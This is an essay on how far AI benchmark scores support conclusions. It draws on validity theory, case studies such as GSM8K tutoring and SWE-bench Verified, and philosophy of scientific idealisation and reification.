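M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the schema means that the scores and the assumptions together imply the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the scores but rejects the conclusion must reject at least one assumption, and can be asked which they reject.

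The simplest case is the step from a test to more items of the same kind. The empirical error of a model f is its average error on the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ is the stored answer, and ℓ gives the error on one item. On GSM8K ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, so a model that misses 100 of 1,000 items has an empirical error of 0.10. The expected error is the average over everything the test could have drawn on:

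R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

E stands for the average over problems X and answers Y drawn at random from the same source as the test items. We cannot observe this quantity, but if the test items meet the conditions in the first row of the table below, the law of large numbers makes the empirical error a good estimate of it.

Weaker conditions may be enough. For example, if developers repeatedly check new versions of a model against one test and keep the best, the model comes to depend on the test, even if they never train on its items. The estimate can still hold, but its margin of error may be much larger.

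For more ambitious conclusions, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps. Researchers define the conclusion they want, list the conditions under which it would follow, and gather evidence for and against each condition. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and may go through the steps again. To make the conditions reusable, the paper breaks large conclusions into smaller inferences and discusses five of them:

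| Inference | What people infer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | From a score on the test items to the expected score on more items like them | The items are independent of the model, come independently from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | From the expected score on one benchmark to scores on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores on one metric tell us about scores on others |
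| Conceptualisation | From scores across benchmarks to performance on the task in general | The benchmark captures what is essential to the task; its data represent the task's range; its metric reflects success |
| Predictability | From the best score of a set of models to the best that any model could do | The models are diverse enough and the dataset large enough; the data include the relevant features |
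| Decision | From performance on a task to a course of action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no harmful wider effects |

### From 90% to a tutor

Suppose a school wants to let a language model help twelve-year-olds with their homework because it scored 90% on GSM8K. In the generalisation step, the school infers from this score that the model would solve about 90% of other problems of that kind. The main threat to this inference is leaked test items, which the school could check for by testing the model on a few hundred new problems that teachers write to the same specification.

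Extrapolating means assuming that the model would also score 90% on other textbooks and under other ways of marking. Absolute scores often fail to transfer even between very similar tests, as happened with the image benchmark ImageNet. The way of marking also matters because pupils read the model's working, which GSM8K doesn't grade. The school could have teachers grade the model's explanations to address this.

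At the conceptualisation step, the school has to say what the task is. If the task is tutoring, GSM8K leaves out most of it. In one GSM8K problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the pupil must find the total. A pupil who answers 24 has probably forgotten to add April's sales, and one who answers 144 has doubled instead of halving. A tutor must work out from the wrong answer what went wrong, then choose a hint that doesn't give the solution away. GSM8K involves no pupils, so even a score of 100% couldn't show that a model does this well.

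This is the weakest step of the argument. The school could avoid it by defining the task more narrowly as solving word problems, which GSM8K represents quite well. But it would then have to assume at the decision step instead that a good solver makes a useful tutor.

The decision also depends on consequences that the benchmark doesn't measure. If the model gets each problem right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten problems on a sheet right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). That may be acceptable for a teacher who checks the sheet before handing it out, but not for a child working alone who can't tell which answer is wrong. The school must also ask whether the tutor works as well for pupils who read poorly, and whether pupils who can always ask for help will stop trying to solve problems on their own.

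The predictability inference plays no part here, because the school isn't claiming that no other model could do better.

A trial with pupils would provide the missing evidence if it measured the pupils' own ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI tools can change the task itself, so a study may find higher scores with AI without giving credible evidence that people's own ability improved. The school should therefore test the pupils without the tutor.

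### Starting from the claim

With such a trial, the school would not need a notion of mathematical ability. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the intended claim and asking whether it concerns a construct or a criterion, their term for something that can be measured directly. "Pupils who use this tutor get higher marks" is about a criterion. To support it from benchmark scores, researchers could show that models with higher scores also produce larger gains in pupils' marks, without having to agree on what the benchmark measures. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* also puts this kind of predictive evidence first.

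Cronbach and Meehl pointed out in 1955 that a correlation with one outcome is enough for someone who cares only about that outcome, but a counsellor has to predict behaviour in situations that no study has covered, so she needs a more general construct. Buyers of general-purpose AI are more like the counsellor. If a school found that models' GSM8K scores correlated with pupils' marks, it would learn little about how well the same models would tutor chemistry.

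Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate their approach with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is that a model can answer such questions, the main issues are whether the items cover the subjects and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is that the model has a general reasoning ability, much more must be true. For example, GPQA scores should agree with other tests of reasoning and should not merely reflect memorised facts. Based only on the evidence in the original GPQA paper, they judged the agreement with other tests to be unverified and were uncertain whether the scores reflect more than memorised facts.

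They acknowledge that their ratings of such claims are subjective, and the framework includes no rule for combining them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses three of the framework's five forms of validity to judge studies of whether AI systems could escape human control, but it had to add its own scoring method to compare how plausible different claims were.

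### When a score has legal consequences

Messick's distinction between measuring well and using a score well matters more when the score can trigger legal duties. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of the riskier models have considerably more obligations. If the benchmarks fail to capture the risk, the classification may become meaningless and give a false sense of security.

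Suppose a regulator puts any model that scores above 80% on some benchmark into a riskier class. The conceptualisation step is already doubtful, since a benchmark measures what a model can do, and the danger also depends on who can use it and for what. Even if the benchmark measured risk perfectly, the regulator would still have to justify the 80% threshold. A lower threshold burdens more harmless models and a higher one lets more dangerous models through, so the right figure depends on how bad each mistake would be. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore want the standard of evidence to rise with the possible harm, and they accept that the same result can justify going ahead in one setting and stopping in another.

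In this example, fairness means fairness to developers. The regulator would have to choose a harness, and on ARC-AGI-3 that choice alone would determine whether GPT-6 Astra fell above or below the line. The rule would also give developers a reason to score low, reversing the incentive that leaderboards have always created. Evidence that a benchmark measures ability well when developers want high scores wouldn't show that it still does under the rule.

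### What follows from a low score

Freiesleben and Zezulka's second case study shows that inferences from a low score need just as many assumptions as inferences from a high one, although people often treat a low score as safer evidence. The study examines the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict life outcomes for American teenagers, using data from a survey that had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. Entrants submitted 160 models, which predicted up to six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

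The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R², which is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs, so even the best model of hardship removed less than a quarter of the squared error. These scores alone do not show that life outcomes are unpredictable.

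The generalisation step is sound. The organisers tested the models on results from the latest round of interviews, which were not yet public, so nobody could have fitted a model to them. The models' ranking was unstable. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time, but this hardly matters because every model did badly.

Extrapolation is less secure. Studies of reoffending and long-term unemployment also report weak predictions, but one study of people in their forties reached 0.53 on the same scale for hourly wages, and another predicted student dropout well. Conceptualisation is also doubtful, because "life outcomes" covers very different things. The survey also concentrated on unmarried parents in large cities, who were poorer than average and faced more uncertainty, and on children at a volatile age.

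The argument fails at the predictability step. To conclude that no model could do better, one must rule out that the models had too little data or lacked important information. The data covered 12,942 features of 4,242 families, only some of whom were available for training. With three times as many features as families, a model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. Important facts were also missing. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey didn't record. Other errors came from coarse or wrongly recorded answers, and from events that happened after the survey interviews.

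Only the last of these causes limits prediction in principle, and it limits only prediction from that survey. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of many life outcomes will probably beat chance but remain poor, particularly for young people in marginalised groups. Claims about what AI can't do need the same treatment. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's first low score on ARC-AGI-3 that the model couldn't play unfamiliar games would have overlooked the harness.

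### A network for reasoning

The procedure works well for tutoring and school grades because people roughly agree on what those are. It helps less with reasoning, because one of its conditions is that the benchmark must capture what is essential to the task, and nobody can check this until someone has said what is essential to reasoning.

In his 2026 paper, Freiesleben argues for nomological networks mainly because he thinks Messick and Kane concentrate on what people may do with a score and say too little about what it measures. He also thinks they spread validity over so many ethical and practical questions that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need the support of such a network. An advantage over Borsboom's account is that researchers can build a network without first proving that language models contain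 an inner property called reasoning.

Psychologists already have a network for reasoning, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in three layers. Freiesleben describes the bottom layer as narrow tasks, such as drawing conclusions from premises, planning several steps ahead, and continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle layer holds broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top layer is a general factor that explains why the broad abilities tend to correlate.

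A benchmark maker who follows this scheme would write a separate test for each task and check that independent tests of the same task agree. The reasoning score is then a weighted average of the task scores. With equal weights, a model that gets 90% on sequences, 80% on logical conclusions and 40% on planning has a reasoning score of 70%. But the average counts as a measure of reasoning only if it relates to other scores as the theory predicts. Across many models, it should rise with working memory scores and be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. A single test such as GSM8K could supply at most one part of the reasoning score.

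### Can a human network be used for language models?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes people, and the relations it finds between abilities need not hold for machines. People who reason well tend to have good working memories, but developers may be able to improve one in a language model without the other. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

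He would still start from the human theory, because it is mature and well supported, and because people who hear that a model "reasons well" will expect it to behave like a person who does. The second reason is better because it doesn't require the human theory to be true of language models. If a model's scores don't follow the human pattern, its developer learns that the word "reasoning" will mislead users and needs a qualification. The human theory is therefore more useful for checking whether a familiar word fits a model than for explaining how language models work.

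Freiesleben's advice on conflicts between network and data is riskier. He thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That may be true, but a researcher who kept rewriting benchmarks until reasoning and working memory scores rose together would have built the human pattern into the tests and could not claim to have found it in the models. Cronbach and Meehl's demand for fresh data offers some protection. Researchers could finalize the benchmarks using one group of models, then check whether the expected relations appear in models they had not yet tested.

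Borsboom objects to the whole approach, arguing that a network can at best give a term a meaning, without connecting it to anything real, and that hardly any psychological terms have a network precise enough to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that the networks in psychology are thin because psychologists can't easily give the same people dozens of tests, whereas a language model can take hundreds. This is a fair reply to the complaint about thin networks, but more tests don't help if researchers disagree about which relations belong in the network.

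Borsboom also says that correlations are never enough, however large they are. Freiesleben agrees that they don't prove a cause, but argues that if reasoning is a real cause of the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data passes a necessary test. If there is no such cause, the fit still gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. But the test is not strictly necessary, because a real cause doesn't always produce high correlations. Cronbach and Meehl note that two tests of the same construct may hardly correlate if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

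Memorised answers could also produce a good fit, as they could with the formula for ability. To rule this out, the network must include a relation that would hold for reasoning but not for memorisation, such as equal success on problems written after the model's training ended.

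## The view that a benchmark is an idealised model of real use

The school's argument for an AI tutor was weakest at the step from word problems to tutoring, because GSM8K involves no pupils. But a test can leave out a lot and still be informative. Engineers learn about aeroplanes from small copies in wind tunnels, and physicists calculate how a stone falls while ignoring air resistance. Philosophers of science have long asked why such simplified models work and when they mislead. Their answers are relevant to benchmarks if a benchmark is also a simplified model, one of the work people want an AI system to do.

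An idealisation is a simplification or distortion that a modeller introduces deliberately, for a purpose. On this view every benchmark is idealised, so calling one unrealistic is a weak criticism unless the critic shows that the missing realism affects the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score. Most of the philosophers behind these ideas were thinking of physics, biology or economics. Applying the ideas to benchmarks is an analogy, and it could fail even if the philosophers are right about science.

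### Omission and distortion

Roman Frigg's *Models and Theories* (2023) introduces the subject with a teacher who wants to calculate how fast children move on a swing. She ignores the colour of the seat and the fact that the neighbours donated the swing. She also treats the ropes as rigid and weightless, puts the child's whole mass at a single point, and assumes no friction or air resistance.

Frigg calls ignoring the colour an abstraction. The model contains nothing about colour, so it is incomplete but not false. The teacher also leaves out friction, but her model covers the forces on the child, which include friction, so a model with gravity alone gets the forces wrong. Frigg counts this as a distortion and reserves the word "idealisation" for such cases. Whether an omission distorts a model therefore depends on what else the model covers.

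He separates both from approximation, which replaces one mathematical expression with another that is close to it. The equation for the swing contains the sine of the angle θ between the ropes and the vertical, which makes the equation hard to solve, so the teacher replaces sin θ with θ itself. With angles in radians, a swing of 22.5 degrees gives θ = 0.393 and sin θ = 0.383, an error of under 3%. At 45 degrees the error is 11%. The teacher also knows exactly what she has dropped, because

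sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + smaller terms

If she puts the θ³/6 back, the error at 22.5 degrees falls to about 0.02%.

A close result is not enough to make an approximation good. Frigg reports three further conditions from the philosopher Jeffry Ramsey: scientists must be able to control the error, rule out that another error happens to cancel it, and have a reason for the approximation besides its fit. For example, a model with many adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, so its fit proves little.

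How much a distortion matters depends on the question. A real swing slows down and stops, but a swing without friction would go on forever. The teacher's model works well for predicting a child's speed over the next few seconds, but it is useless for working out when the swing will stop.

### Reasons to simplify

Scientists have several reasons for using assumptions they know to be false. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Michael Weisberg (2007) distinguishes Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealisation. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each kind has its own justification.

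In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem because they can't yet solve the full one, and expect to put the complications back later. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin held that such simplifications are acceptable as long as scientists could, at least in principle, replace them as science progresses. In minimalist idealisation, scientists keep only the factors that make the main difference and don't plan to add the others, which would obscure the explanation. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists build several models of the same thing that simplify it in incompatible ways, and don't expect to merge them into a single best model.

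In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley disputes these categories, arguing that the minimalist kind is too minimal and that the multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important practice in which scientists use a group of models together.

The categories are still useful for benchmarks because they help identify which criticism applies. A developer who uses short tasks because long ones cost too much is making a Galilean idealisation, and it's fair to ask when the long tasks will be added. A developer who removes everything except arithmetic in order to study arithmetic doesn't need to add anything back, but does need to show that what remains is arithmetic.

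In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that even the basic laws of physics describe what happens only in ideal conditions. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. If the bodies also carry electric charge, the total force is different, so the law gives the right total only where no other force acts. Scientists usually have to create these conditions by shielding an experiment from other influences.

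A benchmark is a shielded situation too. "This system repairs 80% of faults" may be true inside the benchmark and false in an office, where many other things affect the work. The score may still be relevant to the office, because the system's skill at repairing faults may contribute to its work there. But you can't predict the result from that skill alone, just as you can't work out how a charged body moves from gravity alone, even though gravity still pulls on it.

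Angela Potochnik (2017) thinks idealisations are everywhere in science and that scientists often have no reason to remove them, so she rejects the expectation that good science gradually does so. Emily Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* summarises Potochnik's view as one in which the falsehood itself plays an active role. Among benchmarks, automatic grading may be an example. Running a few tests is a crude way to judge a program, but evaluators can easily run the same tests on every system. Panels of engineers would probably judge each program better, but the panels would differ from one another, which would make systems harder to compare.

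### How a false formula measures gravity

Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan edited *Models as Mediators* (1999), which changed how many philosophers think about models. They argued that models are partly independent of both theory and the world. For instance, neither Newton's laws nor measurements of the swing determine that the teacher should treat the ropes as rigid rods, so she has to decide that herself. Because of this partial independence, scientists can use a model as an instrument to investigate both the theory and the world, and they learn from both building and using it. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori, 2026) treats the book as a starting point for artefactualism, a school of philosophers who regard models mainly as tools.

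One of Morrison's examples is the pendulum. Its textbook formula is

T = 2π√(L/g)

T is the time for one full swing there and back, L is the pendulum's length, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. *Dynamics of heavy and buoyant underwater pendulums* explains that the formula holds for an ideal, frictionless pendulum that makes small swings. It is false of every real pendulum, because real pendulums swing through angles that aren't negligible, their mass isn't all at one point, and air or water exerts forces on them.

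Yet people have used pendulums to measure g, and a worked example shows how. Suppose an experimenter releases a one-metre pendulum from 20 degrees and times a full swing at 2.0215 seconds. Rearranging the formula gives g = 4π²L/T² = 9.66, which is 1.5% too low. But she can calculate how much a wide swing lengthens the period:

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + smaller terms)

Here θ is the angle of release. Twenty degrees is 0.349 radians, so θ²/16 is 0.0076, and with the smaller terms the swing takes about 0.8% longer than the simple formula predicts. She divides her measured time by 1.0077 to get 2.006 seconds, and the simple formula now gives 9.81.

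She can correct for buoyancy and the mass of the string in the same way, and stop once the remaining corrections are smaller than the precision she needs. Any remaining gap may be informative. According to *Dynamics of heavy and buoyant underwater pendulums*, careful observation of departures from ideal motion revealed the nature and strength of many of the forces that fluids exert.

The measurement succeeds because the experimenter knows the size of each error. Three features of the pendulum make this possible. The corrections come from a well-tested theory, so she doesn't need to know g beforehand to calculate the effect of a wide swing. That effect is 0.8% for every pendulum released from 20 degrees, whatever its length or weight. And the corrections are small, so she can calculate them separately and combine them without much error.

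### A coding benchmark and a programmer's job

SWE-bench Verified is a good test of the analogy, because each of its 500 problems is a fault from a real software project, with a written description. The philosophers of models did not analyse benchmarks like this one, so the comparison below applies Frigg's distinction and Morrison's example to a new case.

| Part of the job | What the benchmark has instead | Omitted or distorted | A way to estimate the correction |
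|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | Descriptions that people have checked for clarity | Distorted | Remove details from some tasks and let the system ask questions |
| Colleagues | Nothing | Omitted | Have systems work alongside real teams |
| Upkeep of the code | Nothing after the tests have run | Omitted | Have people make later changes to the repaired code |
| The cost of errors | Every failure counts the same | Distorted | Weight failures by what similar ones have cost |
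| Judging the finished work | Tests of one end state | Distorted | Have experienced programmers review a sample of repairs |

On Frigg's criterion, the benchmark distorts requests rather than just leaving out the unclear ones, because it includes requests but makes them clearer than real ones tend to be. OpenAI created the Verified set partly by having programmers remove problems with vague descriptions. This made the test fairer, since a system can't be blamed for failing to guess what someone wanted, but also less like real programming work.

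The correction for unclear requests is among the easiest to estimate. If a system solves 80 of 100 tasks as written and 60 after evaluators remove some details and let it ask questions, its correction is 20 percentage points. A second system might drop from 75 to 70, which would reverse the ranking. While the experimenter with the pendulum could use the same 0.8% for every pendulum, evaluators would have to measure this correction separately for each system.

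Reviews by programmers would reveal the tests' mistakes in both directions, and Ramsey's warning about errors that cancel applies here. Suppose a system passes the tests on 400 of 500 tasks. Reviewers reject 10% of the passing repairs, perhaps because they fix one case and break another, and accept 40% of the failing ones, perhaps because the tests required a particular wording. That is 40 repairs in each group, so the score of 80% is right by luck. If a newer system passes 450 and the reviewers' rates stay the same, they reject 45 passing repairs and accept 20 failing ones. The newer system scores 90%, but the true figure is 425 repairs, or 85%, because the errors no longer cancel even though the tests are no worse than before.

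The cost of errors is harder to correct for, because rare failures can matter most. If one repair in 1,000 causes a breakdown that costs $1 million, breakdowns cost an average of $1,000 per repair, which may be more than the repair is worth. A system with that failure rate has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of getting through 500 tasks without causing a breakdown. Even if the benchmark could detect breakdowns, an evaluator who saw none would know only that the rate was probably below about 0.6%.

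The main obstacle to measuring upkeep is time. Code that works today may be hard to change in two years, but after a two-year study the developer would probably have replaced the system that wrote it. The effect of colleagues is even harder to estimate, because it depends on who they are and how they divide the work. Estimating it requires trials with real users.

Evaluators can estimate some of these corrections by experiment, but they have no theory like Newton's mechanics for calculating them. The pendulum is therefore a better guide to what a sound benchmark would need than to what current benchmarks achieve.

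### Tests for a harmless simplification

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common standard by which an idealisation is harmless if removing it, or replacing it with a correct assumption, would hardly change the model's predictions. Evaluators can apply this standard to a benchmark by restoring one missing factor at a time and checking how much the score changes.

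Whether a benchmark can leave out unclear requests depends on what its score is for. If such requests lower every system's score by 20 points, a buyer choosing the best system can ignore them, but a manager estimating how many repairs will succeed can't. If they lower one system's score by 20 points and another's by five, the buyer can't ignore them either, because the ranking could change.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, propose something similar for benchmarks themselves, although they don't describe it as removing an idealisation. In their example, Air Canada's chatbot promised a bereaved traveller a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian ruling required the airline to honour it. They think scores on general benchmarks would hardly have predicted this failure. A developer could instead have a language model play difficult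 customers, such as a child playing a prank or an angry, stranded traveller, and use fixed rules to check whether the chatbot's replies break the airline's policy. They only presume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, so the case is more an illustration of their argument than evidence for it.

Simulated customers are idealised too. A language model that plays an angry traveller may be more articulate than a real traveller and may give up sooner. Adding imperfect customers to a benchmark that had none is probably an improvement, but the developer or someone else would have to compare the simulated conversations with real ones to find out.

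Restoring one factor at a time can also mislead when factors interact. Suppose a system working alone solves 80% of clear tasks and 60% of vague ones, and adding a colleague who answers questions makes no difference on clear tasks. An evaluator who tests each change separately would expect 60% on vague tasks with a colleague. But the colleague can clear up the vagueness, so the real figure might be 76%, which the evaluator would find only by testing the two changes together.

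Some philosophers would expect this trouble. Sullivan reports that, on what Collin Rice calls the holistic distortion view, nobody can separate the true parts of an idealised model from the false ones. If that is right about benchmarks, restoring one factor creates a new test more than it corrects the old one. This is mostly not a problem for the pendulum, because its corrections are small. Benchmark corrections may well be large, so evaluators should at least test together the factors likely to affect each other, such as vague requests and colleagues.

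They need not rebuild the whole job, however. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have set the standard for checking idealisations too high, and that scientists can justify using a model without fully reversing its simplifications. Wayne goes further in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, arguing that even idealisations that are not harmless or controllable can help explain things. His argument is less useful to people who buy AI systems, because they usually want a prediction, and a model can explain why something happens without predicting how often it will.

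When evaluators can't add a missing factor back into a benchmark, they can compare benchmarks that simplify the job in different ways. If one benchmark has clear requests and automatic grading, and another has vague requests and human reviewers, a system that does well on both probably doesn't owe its success to either simplification. The comparison works only for the simplifications that differ. If ten coding benchmarks all grade a single end state, even perfect agreement among them would not be evidence about maintenance.

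Benchmark makers can also state where their simplifications are safe, just as the teacher can say that her formula works for small angles. For SWE-bench Verified, they might say that the simplifications are safe for clearly described faults in well-tested software, when a programmer reviews every repair. Saxon and colleagues would go further and start from the setting where the system will be used. They describe the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish and solves certain laboratory feeding puzzles faster than chimpanzees. A robot that replaced the wrasse would have to manage the larger fish as cleverly, but it wouldn't need school mathematics, so testing it on GSM8K would be pointless.

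### Mistaking the model for the world

People who work with a model every day can easily forget its limits. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" for a hypothetical world in which researchers check simulations only against other simulations and everything is well defined. They write about forecasts of the weather, the climate and the economy, and urge researchers to distinguish each real quantity from the model quantity with the same name. The temperature in a climate simulation is a number that a program calculates, and may differ from what a thermometer will show.

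The same confusion can arise with benchmarks. On a coding benchmark, a fault is "resolved" when its repair passes the tests, whereas in a company it is resolved when customers stop complaining about it. Researchers who try to raise the benchmark score may believe they are also resolving more faults in the company's sense, and they can't detect the mistake from the benchmark alone.

A model also can't show the risk of an event it has no way to produce. Thompson and Smith point out that many academics and central banks used economic models without a financial sector, in which a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 may well have been impossible. Running such a model more often or more precisely wouldn't have helped. Similarly, a coding benchmark that contains no customer data can't reveal that a system sometimes deletes it.

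Thompson and Smith warn that adding detail to make a model more realistic can make it less accurate. In a complex model, small changes can interact so strongly that modellers struggle to adjust it, and each new process may bring no benefit or even make the results worse. Their mathematical argument concerns systems that change over time and doesn't apply directly to benchmarks, but their practical warning does. A benchmark with simulated clients, managers and deadlines looks more like an office, but it has more parts that can be wrong, and a system's failures are harder to explain.

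Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land, and which one is available depends on the kind of forecast. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can compare hundreds of predictions with what happened. This comparison can show that a sophisticated model is worthless for some purpose. Thompson and Smith note that a detailed weather model run a year ahead contains less information than the historical record for that time of year. A company could test a coding benchmark the same way by checking whether it predicts the success of a new AI system better than the company's own record with earlier systems. If it doesn't, the company should use its record instead.

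"Climate-like" tasks don't allow such a series of checks, because the outcome is too far in the future or happens only once. For these tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts judge how far to trust the model and express that judgement in numbers. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models produced a range that should have contained the temperature in 2100 with a probability of 90%, but the panel's experts put the probability at only about 67%.

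Questions about a single month's work, such as whether a system will repair faults in a particular project, are weather-like. The question of whether companies could safely hand over all their programming is closer to a climate-like one. For climate-like questions, benchmark makers could follow the panel's example. Alongside a score of 80%, they could publish their judgement that there is a two-in-three chance that reviewers in a comparable company would accept between 50% and 80% of the repairs. That judgement could be badly wrong, but a reader who takes the score at face value assumes that the benchmark matches the job perfectly, which is almost certainly false.

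Sometimes the best available model isn't good enough for the purpose. Thompson and Smith helped a group of humanitarian charities decide when to act on forecasts. For heatwaves in Pakistan, they found forecasts several days ahead were reliable enough to act on. For some other hazards, they expected the forecasts to contain almost no useful information, and they planned to tell the charities to decide on other grounds. Similarly, a school with no good benchmark for tutoring would do better to ask its teachers than to rely on GSM8K for lack of an alternative.

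### Whether a benchmark represents anything

Someone could object that a benchmark isn't a model of anything. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are real faults from real projects, so they are a sample of programming work rather than an idealised model of it, just as a handful of grain is a sample of the sack.

The objection is correct about narrow claims. Evaluators need only a proper sample and some statistics, not a theory of models, to predict how a system would do on more problems of the same kind. But the problems are sampled from fault reports rather than from programmers' working days. The programmers who originally repaired these faults could ask each other questions and had to deal with the results of their repairs. The benchmark removes the faults from that setting, so the reader has to decide how much of the setting matters, the same question the teacher faced with the swing.

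Even a plain sample needs interpretation. Sartori gives the example of a cloth swatch in a curtain shop. The swatch has countless properties, including where it was made and how it reached the shop, but customers use it to learn only about properties like colour and fabric. Following the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, Sartori says that an object exemplifies a property when it has the property and refers to it. So a sample can represent, as long as people know which of its properties to pay attention to.

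Sartori defends Frigg and James Nguyen's account of representation, which has four conditions. The model must stand for a target, and it must exemplify certain properties. A key must connect those properties with properties of the target, as a map's scale converts centimetres into kilometres, and the user must attribute the resulting properties to the target. A model can still represent its target if the attribution is false, just as an inaccurate map still represents a country.

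For SWE-bench Verified, the target is a programmer's job and the exemplified property is the share of repairs that pass the tests. Disputes about the benchmark are then mostly disputes about the key. People who read a score of 80% as "does 80% of a programmer's job" are using the simplest possible key, which carries the number over unchanged. Sullivan, who writes about machine-learning models in science, describes a more cautious key. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people on a chequerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board always ends up segregated. No city works like that, so readers may conclude only that cities whose residents have such preferences are susceptible to segregation. By analogy, a score of 80% might support only the claim that the system can often repair isolated faults.

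Another version of the objection treats benchmarks as instruments. A thermometer responds to heat without representing it, and a benchmark may respond to ability in the same way. Saxon and colleagues compare today's benchmarks to the first microscopes, which scientists built for their own research before instrument making became a profession. They want a similar profession for language models, which they call model metrology. Its members would build tests that are limited to a concrete task, generate fresh examples so that systems can't memorise them, and are easy for customers to adapt.

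Saxon and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks to microscopes is mainly about who should build benchmarks, and benchmarks still have to represent real use. They want benchmarks to be ecologically valid, which they define as meaningfully representing the setting where people will use the system. A microscope needs no such representation, because the user puts the object itself under the lens. An evaluator can test the AI system itself, but needs substitutes for the customers, the colleagues and the next two years of use.

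Morrison and Morgan saw no conflict, since they thought that models can work as instruments. *Models: Measuring or Cognitive Instruments?* disputes that models literally measure anything and argues that they are instruments for thinking. In the pendulum example, the weight on its string is the physical instrument, and the formula is the model needed to turn a time into a value for g. A set of coding problems is likewise only an instrument until someone draws a conclusion about programming from the results. Developers don't need a model of the job to run the problems every night and check that a new version hasn't become worse at them, but they do need one if they advertise the score as evidence that the system can replace a programmer.

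## The objection that general ability scores turn an abstraction into a thing

Thompson and Smith's advice to distinguish a model quantity from the real quantity with the same name assumes that the real quantity exists. The temperature in a climate simulation has a counterpart in the real atmosphere, but a published score for "general reasoning" may not refer to anything outside the tests. Critics object to treating such a score as something inside the system that makes it succeed or fail. They call this reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing with causal powers.

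The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called this mistake the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). His main example was the physicists' picture of matter as bits of stuff, each simply located in one place at one moment. Whitehead thought this abstraction had served physics very well, but that people were wrong to take it for a full description of nature. He didn't want them to give up abstractions, because nobody can think without them. But every abstraction leaves something out, and people who forget this are poorly prepared when the missing part matters.

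### How an average becomes a cause

The mistake can happen gradually with test scores. Suppose a researcher tests two language models on arithmetic, logic and planning. The first scores 70 on every test, while the second scores 95, 95 and 20, so both average 70. She needs a heading for the averages and writes "reasoning ability". When a colleague later asks why the second model did so well at logic, she answers that it has good reasoning ability. But the 95 for logic is one of the numbers she averaged, so she is using the score to explain itself.

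The researcher knew about the weak planning score of 20 when she calculated the average, but a buyer can't recover it from the heading. A delivery company that wants a system to plan routes sees two models with equal reasoning ability and buys the cheaper one.

Her explanation would be sound if she had separate evidence of a common cause, such as a part of the model whose disabling lowers all three scores. Borsboom's account of validity requires evidence of this kind. So the charge of reification is that someone is claiming a cause when all they have is an average, and it doesn't prove that the ability is unreal.

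### General intelligence

Psychologists have argued about one such summary for more than a century. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in several subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart, and found that all the correlations were positive. At one school, marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and the weakest pair, musical talent and telling notes apart, correlated at 0.40. Spearman concluded that every result depends partly on a single general intelligence, which he later called g, and partly on something specific to the subject.

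If he was right, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their correlations with g. Tests that correlate 0.9 and 0.8 with g should correlate 0.72 with each other. This leads to a check that doesn't require anyone to measure g. For any four tests,

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

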